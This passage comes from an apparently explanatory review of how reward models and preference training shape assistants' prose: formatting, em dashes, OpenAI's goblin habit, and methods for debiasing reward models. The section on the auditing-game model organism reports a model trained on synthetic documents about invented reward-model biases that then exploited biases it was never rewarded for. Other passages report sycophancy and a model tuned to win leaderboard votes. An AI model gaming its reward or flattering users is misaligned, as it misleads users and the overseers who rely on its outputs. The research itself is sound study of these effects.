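The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, already formats heavily. In best-of-n sampling, all four reward models selected more answers with bold text and lists as n grew. With the reward model biased towards both formats, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The increases are modest, perhaps because some prompts nearly always lead to a formatted answer and others almost never do, so best-of-n sampling has little variation in format to select from.

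They then trained the same model with offline DPO. The policy wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair. All four resulting policies, including the one whose reward model was trained on the filtered data, used both formats more than the starting model did.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that deleting formatted examples from the reward model's training data isn't enough to remove the problem. The result is most interesting for lists, because the reward model had shown no detectable preference for them in the deletion test. Its scores must still have favoured the policy's own lists over its plain answers. The most likely reason is that the two kinds of answer also differed in other ways, such as length or detail, so part of the increase in lists may reflect better content.

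For a clearer view of the growth, Zhang and colleagues switched to an earlier version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning and hardly ever used bold. They compared three methods:

- **Offline DPO** used all the prompts at once, with answers from the starting model.
- **Iterative DPO** split the prompts into three rounds. The latest policy wrote the answers for each round and also became the new reference for the drift penalty.
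- **PPO** scored fresh answers from the policy throughout training.

Both DPO runs used the reward model biased towards bold text and lists. The table also includes two public models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using reward models that had more preference data and no planted bias. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, which is also the judge, and are adjusted for length.

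| Model | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | School maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% | 63.4% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% | 63.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% | 62.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% | 64.0% |
| Public iterative DPO model | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% | 82.1% | 64.0% |
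| Public PPO model | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% | 74.1% | 67.7% |

Iterative DPO made bold text about 70 times as common as in the starting model, while offline DPO made it about 11 times as common, probably because the starting model rarely used bold. If its bold answers were spread evenly over the prompts, only about 2% of prompts would have had one among their five answers, so offline DPO had few chances to reward bold. Once 4% of answers use bold, about 19% of prompts have at least one bold answer, so a second round of training has many more chances to reward it.

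Resetting the reference also weakens the drift penalty, because the penalty in each round applies only to drift from the previous policy. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.2$, the share of lists would rise from 20% to 65% after one full round, 93% after two and 99% after three.

In practice, training can stop well short of the optimum. PPO started with a much weaker penalty than DPO (0.01 against 0.1), but its policy used less formatting than the policy trained with iterative DPO. PPO made only one pass through the data, which may have been too little training for the habit to grow further.

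The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 doubled or tripled, while maths and coding scores rose or fell by only a few points. This fits the argument that style is easier to change than ability. But maths and coding tests don't measure how helpful an explanation is, and the judge tends to score bold text higher, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement was real. The public models show that formatting can increase without anyone deliberately introducing a bias. One of them used bold in 41.5% of its answers, more than any of the policies Zhang and colleagues trained from this starting point.

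Length grows in the same way. Shinoda and colleagues had three unmodified reward models label answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, then used DPO to train each policy on its own labelled answers. Training on FsfairX's labels made the average answer 20% longer for Llama and 28% longer for Gemma. GRM and INF-ORM had shown almost no length bias on RewardBench, but training on their labels also made answers longer. The increases were 11% for Llama and 18% for Gemma with GRM, and 12% and 27% with INF-ORM. Win rates rose even after adjustment for length, so the extra text probably wasn't all padding.

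### OpenAI's goblins

In the best-documented case from a commercial assistant, ChatGPT started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. OpenAI explained why in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026).

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, so staff checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

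The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found a pattern. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy. Nerdy's system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it.

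The system prompt explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward used to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

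This comparison is weaker than a test with counterfactual pairs, because an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the score came from a trained reward model or from an LLM judge with instructions. But the habit could grow as long as answers with goblins scored higher on average, even if the reward didn't favour goblins themselves.

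The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also spread to answers without it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. OpenAI's explanation is that reinforcement learning doesn't keep a habit within the setting that rewarded it, and that reusing a model's outputs can spread it further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word.
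3. The word becomes more common in the answers the model writes during training.
4. Developers use some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on them produces the word even more readily.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The same search showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

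Experiments by Zhao and colleagues, prompted by this case, suggest that reusing outputs could matter a great deal. They fine-tuned small models on answers containing "goblin" under one system prompt and counted the word under others. After training with "You are a helpful assistant", Llama 3.1 8B used it in 60% of answers under that prompt and 50% under the rest. After training with a playful mentor prompt, similar to Nerdy, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, with a gap of 62 percentage points between it and the others. But if a model had first learned to say "goblin" with no system prompt, the habit spread much more widely after later training under a particular persona. The average gap over three such prompts fell from 64 points to 5.

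This evidence suggests that a reward tied to one personality might have done limited damage if the resulting outputs had stayed out of the general training data. OpenAI's finding of equal proportional growth is consistent with this, because a rare word can triple in frequency in ordinary answers and still be rare. However, the experiments used supervised fine-tuning on examples instead of a reward, and the models were far smaller than GPT-5.4. Zhao and colleagues also limited the habit's spread by penalising changes to the answers the model gave without a system prompt. Llama's use of "goblin" then fell from 50% to 6% under other prompts, but stayed above 60% under the training prompt.

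OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction that, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

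OpenAI reports relative increases but not how often the word appeared, so the habit may have been rare in everyday use. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* describes a failed attempt, lasting about an hour, to get GPT models to say "goblin" in simple one-question chats. OpenAI also hasn't reported training the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct test of its explanation. Still, the habit's concentration in one personality, the higher scores for creature words and the examples in the fine-tuning data all suggest that the Nerdy reward caused it.

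### Exploiting biases that training never rewarded

The goblin habit grew because the model happened to produce the word and scored well for it. A policy trained on text about a reward model's biases may not need that trial and error. Anthropic tested this with an experimental model. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) recreated that model using Llama 3.3 70B.

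The researchers first trained Llama on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases as research findings. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example, even when it ruins the dish. The researchers then sampled several answers to each prompt and gave each answer a point for every bias it exploited. They used DPO to train the model to produce answers like the high-scoring ones rather than the low-scoring ones. They kept five biases out of this stage by removing every example to which any of the five was relevant.

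After DPO, the model exploited those five biases more often too. It was trained on text describing them but never rewarded for exploiting them, so it seems to have learned something more general than a set of specific behaviors. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring answers alone made the model exploit the five less often, possibly because the filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant but the answer didn't exploit it.

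The setup made this outcome fairly likely, because the researchers collected high-scoring answers using a system prompt that told the model to maximise its reward-model score. They also tried a harder test in which a news article in the prompt revealed a new bias, such as a preference for bullet points. Over training, Anthropic's original model, a version of Claude Haiku, became 11 percentage points more likely to follow a preference attributed to a reward model than one attributed to someone else, such as a mathematician. The Llama version showed only a small difference, which could be due to chance.

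## What can be traced to reward models in the prose of current assistants

OpenAI could investigate the goblins in its models' answers because it had the reward scores and the training data. Outsiders who study a commercial assistant usually have only its answers. They can measure how often a habit appears and compare the rate with human writing, but they can't tell from this which part of training produced the habit. The best evidence on causes comes from open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training.

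### How often the habits appear

One of the largest counts comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compares 10,000 human web articles from before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine language models. A later update covered ten models and 9,974 topics (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). Graphite calls a word, phrase or sentence pattern a "tell" if a model uses it at least twice as often as the human writers.

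| Pattern | Model | Rate relative to human articles |
|---|---|---|
| "Less X, more Y" comparisons | Claude | 82 times |
| Intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" | Gemini | 13 times |
| Corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" | GPT-6 Astra | 12 times |
| Em dashes | Claude Opus 5 | about the same |
| Em dashes | GPT-6 Astra | 88% lower |

Corrective phrasing is a broad category here. Zamaraeva and colleagues point out that it includes "does not", so the figure of 12 is weak evidence about "not X but Y" in particular.

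Graphite found about 3,700 tells in GPT-6 Astra's articles. That total is hard to interpret because each model wrote thousands of articles from one fixed prompt, while the human articles presumably came from many authors. A single human author would also use many phrases twice as often as the average writer, so some of the tells may show only that a model has a consistent voice.

*Artificial Epanorthosis* measures a narrower habit, the self-correction in lines such as "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." It compares three sizes of Claude with human texts in seven genres. The table shows how often the habit appears per 10,000 words in six of those genres.

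| Genre | Human | Claude | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |

Claude seems to overuse the figure in speeches and underuse it in informal answers, but neither result would be statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. Claude's speech sample was 17 passages of a few hundred words, so its rate is based on roughly 20 uses. The human speeches include some by Lincoln and Jefferson, so the comparison also mixes genre with period.

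Detector errors may distort these results more than the sample size does. In a separate test of an Italian version of the detector, 82% of its hits in model text were real self-corrections, compared with 17% in human text. If the English version had the same error rates, the corrected figures would be about 27 for Claude and 2.5 for people in oratory, and 1.1 and 1.4 in informal answers. Claude's overuse in speeches would then be much larger than the table shows, and its underuse in informal answers would almost disappear.

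The gap is clearer in Mandarin. Peng and colleagues found 0.94 uses of "not X, but Y" per 10,000 characters in human writing and 2.4 to 8.7 in the answers of five commercial models, though the human texts answered different prompts and contained only 38 uses. People seemed to use the construction more selectively. Of the 33 human uses that could be classified, 64% were necessary in context, compared with 46% of the models' uses.

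Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted features that earlier research had linked to slow or difficult reading. These include stacks of three or more nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it") and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one ("The whole conversation is eating its own tail"). All nine recent commercial and large open-weight models in the study used these inanimate subjects and rare word pairs more often than people did. The comparison is weakest for chat, because the human baseline there was film and television subtitles, and dialogue is usually simpler than explanation. Clark and colleagues didn't test readers, so the study doesn't measure how much these features slow reading.

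### Habits that change between releases

The em dash is the best-known sign of AI writing, but the newest models hardly use it. The table combines two studies with different writing tasks, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | *The Last Fingerprint* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | *The Last Fingerprint* |
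| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | *The Last Fingerprint* |
| Human essayists | 3.23 | *The Last Fingerprint* |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.92 | Franzen |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | Franzen |

Claude Opus 5.5 used about one em dash per 67,000 words, a drop of more than 99% from Opus 5. Even GPT-4.1's rate was within the human range, which was 0.33 to 17.12 across the eight published essays in the baseline.

Other habits persisted or gave way to new ones. Opus 5.5 had 2,548 tells, only 4% fewer than Opus 5. It largely dropped "is genuinely", which Opus 5 used 26 times as often, but it used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Only 45% of the tells found in GPT-6 Astra or its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, appeared in both. Astra's overall choice of words was slightly further from human writing than Sol's.

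Opus 5.5 did improve on Opus 5 on broader measures. Its word choice was closer to that of the human articles. It also had lower rates in 19 of the 21 comparisons of difficult features by Clark and colleagues, although only eight of those differences were clearly larger than sampling error.

The best-known habits have faded faster than the rest, which suggests that developers target them. Druck told Franzen that he suspects this, though Graphite's data can't confirm it. *The Last Fingerprint* cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company had adjusted how often ChatGPT uses em dashes in response to user preference. A low count of some feature in a current assistant's prose therefore doesn't show that its reward model has no preference for that feature, because the developer may have corrected the habit separately.

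### Pretraining text, examples and prompts

A habit may begin in the pretraining text. In *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026), the computer scientist Mustafa Ocal argues that models use em dashes because admired authors do and developers give those authors' work extra weight. He offers no data. He also says that the default behaviour has barely changed because the underlying text hasn't, but the counts above contradict this. Pretraining may explain how a model learned to use em dashes, but it can't easily explain a 99% drop from one release to the next.

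Pretraining text now also contains the writing of earlier assistants, which complicates using base models as a baseline. Among the 13 models studied in Mahapatra's *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of "delve into", at 178 times the rate in a large collection of mostly human text. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, so its pretraining text could have included a lot of ChatGPT's prose. A habit that a model has before any preference training may still have started with another company's reward model.

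System prompts are another possible source, especially in consumer apps, but they can't explain all the counts. *The Last Fingerprint* measured GPT-4.1's high rate of em dashes without a system prompt. Peng and colleagues sent the commercial models a single user message each and still found they overused the Mandarin construction.

The example answers used in supervised fine-tuning are harder to separate from reward. If an earlier assistant wrote them, they carry the habits its own training rewarded, as happened with the goblins. A jump in a habit after supervised fine-tuning therefore shows that the latest round of preference training wasn't responsible, but an earlier reward model could still be the original source.

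### Comparisons before and after each stage

Post-training as a whole changes a model's style greatly. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written passages at similar lengths. Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, flagged 9.2% of the base models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. Detectors are probably trained mainly on the output of finished assistants, so these rates measure resemblance to an assistant more than distance from human prose.

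Word counts suggest that post-training is associated with less human-like word choice. Juzek and Ward found 814 words that Llama 3.2 3B used significantly more after post-training, and all but one were also more common than in the human text. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base model, Llama 3.1, produced the English closest overall to human writing.

Mahapatra reached the opposite conclusion after comparing four base models with their instruction-tuned versions. None of the four differences in average style was statistically significant. But the results were noisy and the test had little power, so they don't show that post-training has no effect. OLMo-1B's average rose from 8 to 105 times the human rate, and even that was not significant. Headers seem to account for most of the higher average. The instruction-tuned version used them at 2,097 times the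 human rate, which by itself would contribute about 87 to an average over the study's 24 features.

The most informative comparison for formatting is in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), where Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, using an open collection of training data called Dolci. DPO made bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes more common in the model's answers than they were after supervised fine-tuning.

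They also tested whether the preference pairs could predict what the model would learn:

1. A sparse autoencoder identified features that were more active in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, or less active.
2. The size of each difference served as a prediction of how much that feature would change during DPO.
3. After training, the researchers measured the actual changes in the model's answers.

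The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in the changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), but were less accurate for particular types of prompt ($R^2 = 0.58$). When the researchers excluded the pieces of text that contained a format from preference training, the format's rate fell back towards its earlier level. The preference data was therefore a cause of the extra formatting, at least for this model and dataset.

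DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, so the experiment shows the effect of preference labels more directly than that of reward-model errors. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes Dolci, reports that the preference data for its chat model include pairs from a GPT judge, so the labels weren't purely human. The developers found that such pipelines often promote overly long answers, and they adjusted the data to favour brevity.

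Bhalla and colleagues found that after supervised fine-tuning, the model already scored high on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users. DPO changed those scores only slightly, although it increased praise for users who proposed speculative ideas in physics. Most of this model's flattery therefore predates its preference training, unlike most of its formatting.

Peng and colleagues provide the best stage-by-stage figures for a phrase, "not X, but Y". The table shows the change in its uses per 10,000 characters on prompts that both versions of a model answered.

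| Model family | Base to supervised fine-tuning | Supervised fine-tuning to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 / Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | – |
| MiMo | +0.131 | – |
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | – |

In both model families with a DPO version, DPO added more than supervised fine-tuning did. The earlier increases are less certain. OLMo's first increase becomes a decrease without the answers that hit the length limit, and much of MiMo's comes from repetition within a few answers.

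These increases are also far too small to explain how often the commercial models use the construction. Ten of the 12 open versions used it less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, about half the human rate or lower. Preference training raised the rate in the open models, but the commercial models' higher rate must come from different data, stronger training or some other source.

Studies of other models also link preference training to style. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), preference training strengthened internal features for punctuation such as em dashes in a small Gemma model, but the effect was less obvious in a larger one. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that preference fine-tuning made a model's first answer 71 characters longer on average and amplified traits that people reward. When length was controlled for, specificity was the trait that best predicted people's ratings, so some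 of the change was probably an improvement.

Post-training can increase or decrease a model's use of em dashes, depending on the recipe. Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO increased em dashes in Llama 3.1 8B, but Meta's post-training of the same base model removed them. *The Last Fingerprint* reports four em dashes in about 8,000 words from the base model and none in about 9,000 words from Meta's finished version. Headings, lists and other formatting fell from 28 instances to five. The pretraining text can't explain why the two recipes had opposite effects on em dashes, because both started from the same base model.

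### Habits from other kinds of reward

Reinforcement learning can also change a model's prose even when no reward model scores its style. Clark and colleagues suggest that the dense phrasing of recent assistants comes from training on maths and code, where a program checks the answer and nobody checks whether the wording is clear. If such training also limits length, a model may learn to leave out words that help the reader.

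They tested the idea with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each description had two correct phrasings, one usually shorter than the other, for example because it omitted an optional "that". The reward was based on correctness, with points subtracted for length. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, every run with a length penalty ended up using the shorter phrasing almost all the time. The preference carried over to similar constructions that the model hadn't practised, but to only one of four unrelated ones.

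In the runs without a length penalty, the reward favoured neither phrasing, yet some runs ended up using the shorter one almost always and others almost never. These runs differed only in their random seed, and they had no drift penalty either. A strong verbal habit therefore doesn't prove that something in the reward favoured it.

The experiment used a tiny model and an artificial task. Olmo 3 provides some supporting evidence, since its reasoning model had more of the difficult features than its chat model, which had more than the base model. Reward models also seem an unlikely cause of compression, because several favour longer answers.

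The evidence suggests that preference training explains much of the added formatting in some open models and part of the increase in contrastive phrasing. It explains little of the flattery in the one model where researchers separated the training stages, and probably little of the dense prose. Nobody outside the companies can run these comparisons on commercial assistants, for which the goblins remain the clearest case of a developer tracing a habit to a reward.

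### The incentive from public rankings

Developers may also choose to reward a style because it wins votes. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. The version on Arena was an experimental one that Meta had optimised for conversation, different from the one people could download. Users noticed that it wrote long, chatty answers full of emojis.

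Arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests so that people could read the answers. They said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and they updated their leaderboard policies to reinforce fair and reproducible evaluation. They also added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it entered in 32nd place.

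The gap between 2nd and 32nd place may reflect more than style, because the two versions could have differed in other ways. But the experimental version's manner matches what Movva and colleagues found in Arena votes, which favoured jokes, exclamation marks and emojis. A reward model trained on those votes could predict them accurately, yet training an assistant with it could still produce one that many people would find tiresome. Arena's style adjustments reduce the incentive to write this way, but only for the features they include.

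### Written guidelines

Developers also publish rules for how their assistants should write. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* ranks direct and hedged answers in the same order Fein and colleagues used to test reward models, but adds "no answer" between the hedged right answer and the hedged wrong one. In its published 2025 system prompts, Anthropic told Claude to avoid lists in casual conversation and to avoid emojis unless the user asked for them or had just used one.

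Instructions of this kind work for formatting when they are in the prompt. *The Last Fingerprint* asked 12 models for essays in flowing prose without Markdown. Eleven stopped using headings, bold text and lists, and the twelfth rarely used them. The effect on em dashes varied more between models. The same instruction cut Claude Opus 4.6's rate by 98% but GPT-4.1's by only 14%. In another run, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when explicitly told not to use any. *Artificial Epanorthosis* reports that a one-line instruction cut self-corrections in Italian by half to nearly three-quarters.

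It is much less clear whether a guideline works as a goal for training. The best test would be to train the same model with and without the guideline, but no developer seems to have published one. Graphite's results for Claude suggest that it might work. Graphite scored articles for what Anthropic calls "mannered prose", meaning metaphor and flourish in place of direct expression. The score fell from 16.75 for Opus 5 to 10.57 for Opus 5.5, compared with 6.65 for the human articles. Graphite's prompt didn't ask for plainer writing, so the change came from the model. However, Claude Opus 5 did the scoring, and the data don't show which training decision caused the change.

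Testing whether a guideline on hedging works requires checking a model's claims as well as counting its hedges. GPT-6 Astra wrote "not necessarily" 17 times as often as Claude Opus 5.5, and Graphite's researchers describe Astra's prose as more qualified. That would follow OpenAI's ranking only if the qualifications appeared mainly where the model was likely to be wrong.

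## Methods for removing style biases and their side effects

Developers can try to remove a style bias from the preference data, the reward model's architecture, or the internal activations of a finished reward model. Most published methods weaken the bias they target, but some overcorrect by reversing it or by removing a preference that tracked quality. Another risk is bias substitution, where a policy that can no longer exploit one bias may exploit another. Tests on the reward model alone can miss both problems.

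### Changing the preference data

Deleting the pairs that contain a feature is simple, but it leaves the reward model with no evidence about that feature. After Zhang and colleagues deleted every formatted example, policies trained on the resulting reward model still ended up using more formatting.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added evidence instead, in the form of counterfactual pairs for further training:

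1. Simple programs and a language model check both answers in each original pair for a feature such as jargon.
2. If neither answer has the feature, GPT-4o rewrites the rejected answer to include it.
3. The original chosen answer and the rewritten rejected answer form a new pair, with the chosen answer still marked as the winner.
4. The researchers mix the new pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, to keep the data from becoming too unusual, and fine-tune the reward model on the mixture.

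Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between the models' skew rates and those of human readers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points, and scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The improvement was very uneven across the five features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
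| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before the extra training, the models chose structured answers about as often as readers did and flattering ones less often, so the training had no excess preference for either to correct.

The design of the pairs makes overcorrection likely. The added feature appears only in losing answers, so a larger penalty on it always reduces the loss on these pairs, and only the rest of the data limits the penalty. The reward model therefore learns to penalize the feature rather than ignore it. This is appropriate for jargon, which readers mostly disliked, but not for structure, which they usually wanted. Adding the feature to the winning answer in an equal number of pairs would bring the model closer to ignoring it.

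He and colleagues built similar pairs but used RewardExplainer to find the features, so they didn't need to know the biases in advance. They also checked that the winning answer was still better after the rewrite. They report that training on these pairs reduced reward hacking and largely preserved the reward model's general ability. The results of an automatic search depend heavily on which of the discovered preferences the researchers treat as faults. For example, RM-Mistral-7B preferred precise statements of uncertainty, and a reward model trained to reject all such statements would penalise honest probabilities along with invented ones.

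### Separating quality from style

Another approach is to score quality and style separately within the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 design, splits the score into a quality component and a length component. This approach works only for features the developer has specified in advance.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, try to avoid that requirement with a design called CausalRM. An encoder splits the model's internal representation of an answer, $h$, into a part $z^c$ that should contain the causes of human preference and a part $z^{nc}$ for everything else. The score depends only on $z^c$. Training minimises

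$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}^{c}_{\text{KL}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}^{nc}_{\text{KL}} - \lambda_4 \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ penalises the model if $h$ can't be rebuilt from the two parts together. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of a second predictor, which predicts the human choice from $z^{nc}$ alone. Because of the minus sign, the encoder learns to make this predictor fail, so that $z^{nc}$ contains nothing useful for predicting preferences.

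Yang and colleagues report better accuracy on maths and dialogue, and less sensitivity to length and sycophancy. But the objective doesn't identify which features are style. It separates information by whether it helps to predict the labels, and style often does. In the Skywork data, for example, answers with lists are usually preferred to answers without them. The objective therefore encourages the encoder to keep list formatting in $z^c$, the part that sets the score. The limit on $z^c$ might remove a cue that better evidence of quality makes redundant, but a cue that still improves the predictions should remain.

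### Removing a direction from a finished model

Fein and colleagues edit a reward model without retraining it. They take examples with and without a feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge, and record the model's final-layer representation of each. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction for the feature:

$$p = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\lVert \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-} \rVert}.$$

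They then subtract the part of each new representation that lies along this direction:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the edit removes the direction completely. If the score is $r = w^\top h + b$, the edited score is

$$r_{\text{null}} = r - \alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p).$$

The correction is therefore large when an answer has a lot of the feature and the reward model weights that direction heavily.

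Everything depends on finding the right direction. Suppose a representation contained only two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, with weights of 2 and 1. If $p$ pointed exactly along length, the edit would leave weights of 2 and 0. But if the longer examples used to find $p$ were also more often correct, $p$ might come out as (0.6, 0.8). Then $w^\top p = 2$, and the new weights would be

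$$(2,\,1) - 2\,(0.6,\,0.8) = (0.8,\,-0.6).$$

The edit would remove more than half the credit for correctness and turn the bonus for length into a penalty.

The edit worked well for hedging. All five reward models became more favourable to hedged wrong answers and lost less accuracy when the correct answer had a hedge. After the edit, every model preferred the direct version of an answer on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged version on questions it got wrong. The edit removes the same direction for every question, so it can't have added information about which answers were correct. The scores probably already contained a weak signal of correctness that the nearly constant penalty on hedges had hidden.

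Bias related to stated confidence was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues removed the directions for the confidence labels "low", "medium" and "high" at three strengths. The table shows the correlation between the label each model preferred and whether it identified the correct answer.

| Reward model | Unedited | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
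| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Complete removal doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the two Llama models, whose preferences were better calibrated to begin with. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the edit reverses the direction and leaves almost nothing useful in any model. A developer would need questions with known answers to choose the right strength.

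The length edit narrowed the accuracy gap between short and long correct solutions for DeBERTa, which favoured long ones, and for the newer models, which penalised them. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the edited models chose the best of 64 answers to school maths questions, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. On AlpacaEval prompts, the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five models. Fein and colleagues derived a new length direction from AlpacaEval answers for this test instead of reusing the one from maths, so a developer may need a separate direction for each kind of request.

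### Biases that resist a linear edit

A reward model should favour a user's answer only when it is correct. On questions it could answer without help, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured the user's answer 96% of the time when that answer was correct and 24% of the time when it was wrong. Fein and colleagues tried to remove a direction for agreement, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing some other loss. Both kinds of agreement seem to lie along the same direction.

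They also class sensitivity to a particular language model's style as resistant. Unlike a hedge, which looks much the same wherever it appears, this sensitivity can come from many sources that vary with the prompt, and it is mixed up with the content of the answer.

A reward model can easily detect a list, but the right score for a list depends on the request. Removing a single direction that represents lists would remove a similar bonus from a how-to guide, where readers probably want a list, and a letter of condolence, where they don't.

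### SteerRM, CIRM and BiasReducer

Three other methods also edit a finished reward model, but they differ in what they change.

SteerRM, from Sun and colleagues, modifies activations in the early layers, using the sparse-autoencoder features from their study of Markdown. It ranks features by how much more active they are on the Markdown version of an answer than on the plain version, favoring those that respond consistently across pairs. It then sets the top ten to zero and rebuilds the activations from the rest.

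CIRM, from Shinoda and colleagues, measures how strongly the activity of each neuron in the reward model correlates with an answer's length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the prompt. It then fixes the most strongly correlated neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values, so their activity no longer varies between answers.

The table shows RM-Bench accuracy for both methods and for two simpler corrections that Shinoda and colleagues tested. One subtracts a fixed amount from the score per character. The other, from Huang and colleagues, estimates how score varies with length across many answers and subtracts that effect. The last column would be close to zero for a model that ignored style.

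| Reward model | Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Llama models, average | None | 88.1 | 74.2 | 46.2 | 41.9 |
| | SteerRM | 83.0 | 73.1 | 53.5 | 29.5 |
| GRM (Gemma 2 2B) | None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 41.0 |
| | CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 38.6 |
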